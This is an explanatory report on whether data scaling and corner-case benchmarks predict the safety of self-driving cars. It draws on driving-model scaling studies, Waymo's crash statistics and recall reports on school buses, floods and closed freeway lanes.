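With the corrected exponent of 0.28, reducing the data term to a hundredth takes about 14 million times as much data, instead of 10^20 times. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the more pessimistic figure because it offers Meteor as the remedy. But no car company could collect even 14 million times as much driving data, so the corrected exponent still supports a milder version of the argument.

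### Measured scaling in driving models

Researchers have now measured scaling in driving models, for which language models are at best an indirect guide. Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained a driving model on up to 4 million examples, or about 30,000 hours of driving (*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Its average displacement error (ADE) was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data reduced the error by about 12%.

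Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings from NVIDIA. They measured the error at the end of a three-second path and found that it fell toward a floor as a power law of training hours, with an exponent of about −0.4. According to their fit, the floor makes up about 93% of the error that remains at 8,192 hours, so unlimited data could remove only about 7% of it. They estimate that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours.

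Some of this error floor is due to the small model. A larger model reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. Another part may come from scenes with several acceptable paths, where no planner can predict which one the recorded driver chose.

These averages mostly reflect simple driving. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8% of the examples show lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. At 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.73 for turns and 1.54 for lane changes. The fitted curve for lane changes also falls more slowly than the curve for lane keeping and levels off at a higher error.

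But the gains were not clearly smaller for the less common manoeuvres. The last doubling of the data reduced the error by about 2.5% for both lane keeping and lane changes, and by 3.5% for turns. The larger model reduced the data needed for lane changes by 78%, compared with 64% for lane keeping. However, lane changes are a hundred times as common as Waymo's long-tail segments, so this is weak evidence about corner cases.

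### Scaling in closed-loop tests

A lower open-loop error did not always lead to better driving in simulation. When Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated motorways with little traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped increasing at about one kilometre, once the training set reached 256 hours. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the safety score rose quickly at first and more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest that further gains in safety may depend more on which scenes the data contain than on how many.

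Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, found steadier progress at Waymo. They had 447,000 hours of driving data and increased model size and the amount of data together. As they used more computing power for training, the number of failed scenarios in closed-loop simulation kept falling, though it too seemed to approach a lower limit. They had selected these scenarios to be interesting and varied, so this is the best evidence here that scale helps beyond ordinary traffic.

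Baniodeh and colleagues' definition of failure weakens this evidence somewhat. A scenario counts as failed if the model causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver, so fewer failures could mean a closer match to human pace rather than fewer crashes. The researchers also don't know whether the floor is a real limit. They suspect it comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the basic scene descriptions the model received instead of camera images.

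They think their open-loop and closed-loop results agree, unlike those of earlier studies, because they changed only the scale of a single simple design. Earlier studies compared models with different designs and training methods. This explanation would also fit the results from CODA and Fail2Drive, which both compare different designs. If it is right, a higher average is probably better evidence of progress when a developer enlarges one model than when a buyer compares two different ones. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Naumann and colleagues also scaled up a single design and saw no closed-loop gain after 256 hours.

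### What the models learn from more data

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside driving models for the cause of such plateaus. They trained different kinds of models on recorded traffic. The collision and progress scores of the model that learned by imitation levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours.

Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a nearby vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead from a driving model's internal state. If a probe succeeds, the model has represented that information in some form. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring irrelevant distant vehicles, but shortly before a near-collision, they often registered the critical vehicle too late.

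The models also drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random, although an emptier road should be easier. The models apparently relied on irrelevant traffic as a cue. When the researchers replaced a wrong prediction inside a model with the correct one, the planned path usually became safer, which suggests that the late predictions contribute to the bad plans.

Average accuracy may rise without much benefit in rare events because following the car ahead at a safe distance is enough in most scenes, and a model can learn that rule without learning to recognise danger. The experiment used simplified scenes without traffic lights, and a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated way, so larger systems may perform better than the results suggest.

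### Which data to add

More ordinary data can help a model handle a new kind of event if the event combines familiar parts. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 scenario types from training, one of them steering around an obstacle at motorway speed. With 50,000 examples of other driving, the model did much worse in these two types than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap largely closed, and for the motorway obstacles the error was lower than in the similar types. The model had seen fast driving and, separately, slow steering around obstacles. This contradicts the assumption that ordinary examples are only noise, although it doesn't show that a model could handle an object unlike anything in its data.

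Adding examples of the weak spot itself was far more efficient. Zheng and colleagues chose two scenario types with poor results and increased their share while keeping the total at 2 million examples:

| Scenario type | Examples | Change in number | ADE | Change in ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | +45% | 0.711 | −10% |
| | 21,836 | +339% | 0.529 | −33% |
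| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | +131% | 0.653 | −17% |
| | 2,569 | +300% | 0.593 | −25% |

(Zheng and colleagues describe the smaller increases as doubling the data, and they give the last improvement as 22.8%, but the errors they list imply about 25%.)

By their scaling law, quadrupling the dataset from 2 million to 8 million examples would reduce the average error by about 23%. For joining a main road, they achieved a similar improvement with 1,926 additional examples instead of 6 million. Some of that improvement may be luck, since they had picked types in which the model did badly, and a retrained model would probably have done a little better there anyway. But the error fell again each time they added examples, which is hard to explain by luck. The test was open-loop, so it can't show whether the car also drove more safely.

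Some evidence from closed-loop tests supports this. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a method for converting driving videos from different sources to match the cameras of the car in training. It attributes the improvement in rare scenarios to wider coverage, not just more data. In one such scenario, a worker or police officer directs traffic by hand, and the car must obey the person instead of the road markings. NVIDIA's recordings contained far more of these long-tail scenes than Waymo's, which had few or none, and *OpenLongTail* recommends choosing sources by what they contain.

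## Do results on corner-case tests predict what happens on public roads?

To show that a corner-case test predicts safety, researchers would need a system's test scores from before its release and a count of its failures on the road afterwards. Suppose a new release drives on too early in five of 1,000 simulated encounters with stopped school buses. If the fleet then meets 10,000 such buses on the road, the test predicts about 50 violations. A count of 500 would discredit the test. A count near 50 would support it, but one match could be luck, so researchers would have to make the comparison for many kinds of scene and many releases.

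No public study appears to compare results on corner-case tests with what happens on public roads. Most of the planners on the leaderboards for WOD-E2E, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are research models that have never carried passengers. Even with the right data, the link might be hard to see, because companies hold back releases that do badly in testing, so the ones that reach the road would all have similar scores.

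A higher test score also may not always carry over to public roads. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that large changes in driving behaviour could leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. When they changed how a simulated car carried out a planner's commands, some gains from training on the score turned into losses. The same could happen with a real car, which also carries out commands differently from a simulator.

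Researchers can make a test more realistic by basing it on real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) does this with nuCrash, a set of simulated crashes and near-crashes modelled on real ones. The results of five planners differed much more on nuCrash than on the ordinary traffic of nuScenes. nuCrash therefore distinguishes planners better, but nobody can check whether it ranks them correctly until the planners have driven on public roads.

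### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes detailed crash data for its driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It then counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any injury. The results for injury crashes vary by type:

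| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo had 183 injury crashes of all severities, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

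These intervals don't include uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo assumes, for example, that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. Results for single cities can be even less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the distance driven there, with a 15% chance of having none.

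Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, close to the current figures. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

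This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver would on the same streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. The comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low, although its fleet has almost certainly passed RAND's 275 million miles.

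The crash record is much less informative about corner cases. It classifies crashes by how the vehicles collided, not by what was unusual about the scene, so its crash types can't be matched with the categories of a test set such as WOD-E2E. It also omits dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. Such events do appear in recall reports, which manufacturers file with the American regulator, NHTSA, to describe safety defects.

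### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

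In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that the fleet had probably done the same thing before, since it drove about two million miles a week. Waymo eventually linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped.

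The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

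In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

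Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped correctly for school buses and then moved off too soon. WOD-E2E has a category for special vehicles, which may include school buses, but even a clip of a stopped bus could easily miss this fault. The test scores a plan for the next five seconds, and a planner that keeps the car still for that long can get full marks. To catch the fault, a test would have to run until the bus folded in its stop arm.

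### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its perception system had worked at least partly, and the error was in planning. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent repair, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

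The public test set WOD-E2E includes flooded roads in its debris category. Whether a test would reveal the mistake depends on how it scores plans. PDMS checks for collisions with labelled objects, which do not normally include water. A plan that slows down but enters the flood could therefore score higher than one that stops, because it makes more progress. Waymo's human raters could mark the plan down, but only if they judged the water too deep.

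### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

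Waymo's cars were involved in incidents in closed lanes again in the autumn, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another case, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic across the whole freeway. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its 4,488 vehicles. It has not yet completed a repair. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

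A lack of test scenes can hardly explain these failures. Construction zones are among the most common events in public test sets. They make up a large share of nuReasoning's clips and appear in WOD-E2E and Bench2Drive. SteerVLA's high score on construction zones in simulation doesn't predict how that research model would handle a real freeway closure at night, and it isn't direct evidence about Waymo's very different system. Police vehicles weaving across every lane to slow traffic are probably much rarer in the test sets.

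Waymo filed another recall at the same time, over how its cars handle intersections where police direct traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had finished updating the software on 6 November. NVIDIA's recordings include scenes with hand signals, but a short clip would reveal this fault only if the officer disappeared from view at the right moment.

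### How a safe fleet can keep failing in one kind of scene

A crash rate, like average accuracy, combines all kinds of events, so a fleet can handle a rare kind badly nearly every time without visibly changing the rate.

The school-bus violations show how little a rare failure can affect the overall crash rate. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 of them. If one such violation in a hundred injured somebody, the expected number of injury crashes would be 0.25, compared with 183 in Waymo's record and the 1,024 expected with human drivers. Even with ten times as many violations, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%. For parents in Austin, though, the chance that a car will stop for a school bus matters more than the average over all driving.

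A fleet is also more likely than a group of human drivers to repeat a mistake, because its cars share the same software. One driver may misread a line of cones that the next reads correctly, but when Waymo's software misread such scenes, seven cars entered closed lanes in a single day. One good repair corrects the whole fleet, but one bad update can make every car worse, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. Waymo's crash comparison combines all releases, so it can't show whether a particular release was worse than the one before.

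### Why new cities bring different events

The natural frequency of an event depends on where and when the cars drive. Suppose that an event occurs once in 10 million miles in a company's old cities and once in a million miles in its new ones. If the new cities account for a tenth of the driving, the rate for the whole fleet is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 per million miles

which is almost twice the old rate of 0.1, although neither the software nor any city has changed. Some events, such as driving in heavy snow, may be entirely new to the fleet.

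Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, but its published crash comparison covers only five. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars encountering unexpected situations as the service expands. New types of road also bring unexpected situations. A taxi confined to city streets never has to interpret a closed freeway ramp, so years of safe driving in Phoenix could not reveal the fault that appeared there in April.

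As a fleet drives more miles, it also meets rare events more often. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would come up about every five weeks for a fleet driving two million miles a week, and about every week at ten million. The public may hear of more failures even as the failure rate per mile falls.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A benchmark score measures a research model under restricted conditions, so it can underestimate or overestimate how well a deployed car would perform. In WOD-E2E the model works from camera images, while Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate system that checks each proposed path. A planner that misses a grey box in a camera image might have avoided it with lidar. But these additions also introduce faults that a camera-only test can't include, such as an outdated map.

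NAVSIM also differs from road driving in how often the model makes a decision. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test of 12,146 scenes, in which the model chooses one path per scene and receives one score for it. A car on the road makes a new decision many times a second, so it can recover from a poor plan or abandon a good one, as happened with the school buses.

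A driverless taxi can also stop and ask a person for help. The benchmarks don't provide that help, and some penalise waiting. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that stands still for 180 seconds counts as blocked. A cautious planner that stops in front of something it doesn't understand could therefore score little better than one that crashes. Developers have reasons to discourage needless stops, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, but this scoring can't measure how well a planner recognises that it needs help.

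Remote assistance can also fail. On 12 January, the car in Austin sent a sensible question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. A test of the software alone might have counted that encounter as a success up to the assistant's reply.

Companies can also reduce risk by avoiding an event. Waymo responded to the flood by temporarily keeping its cars away from roads that might flood, and to the closed lanes by taking its cars off the freeways. Both measures reduce how often the cars meet the event, while a corner-case test estimates only how often they handle it badly. A system that scores poorly on floods could therefore be safe in a service that stops in heavy rain, provided the forecasts and maps are right.

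### Waymo's own tests and what outsiders can check

Companies run private scenario tests that come closer to testing the deployed system. Waymo (2023) cited collision-avoidance tests, reconstructions of fatal crashes and its early road record as evidence of safety. Its collision-avoidance tests compare the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics, which include impaired and inattentive drivers.

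Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The selection of scenes favours the software because the human drivers had failed in all of them, so their success rate was zero by definition. Waymo's cars have different weaknesses, and a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include a case where the software classifies the car as blocking a school bus.

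The company also simulates tens of billions of miles and uses an automated critic to look for poor driving in simulation and on the road. These tests can include the maps, sensors and onboard checks that public benchmarks leave out. Outsiders can't tell how often the tests contain a given event, how the software scored, or what result would have stopped a release.

The recalls roughly indicate how far a pass can be trusted. Waymo released the August 2025 software after its usual checks, so those checks either missed the school-bus fault or found it and didn't prevent the release. The company then deployed its correction "following successful validation", and most of the incidents known to NHTSA came later. Cars also entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update. Some of the later incidents had other causes, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer, and the updates may still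 have lowered the failure rate. Nobody outside the company can calculate by how much without knowing how many school buses and closed lanes the cars met before and after the updates.

Outsiders can check the crash comparison much more thoroughly. Waymo provides files with its mileage, the human benchmarks and an identifier for each crash, so researchers can match crashes to the reports Waymo must send to NHTSA. They can also recalculate the crash reductions or try other assumptions about unreported crashes. A similar file for rare events could list every encounter with a stopped school bus, along with the software release, the result predicted in simulation and what the car did on the road.
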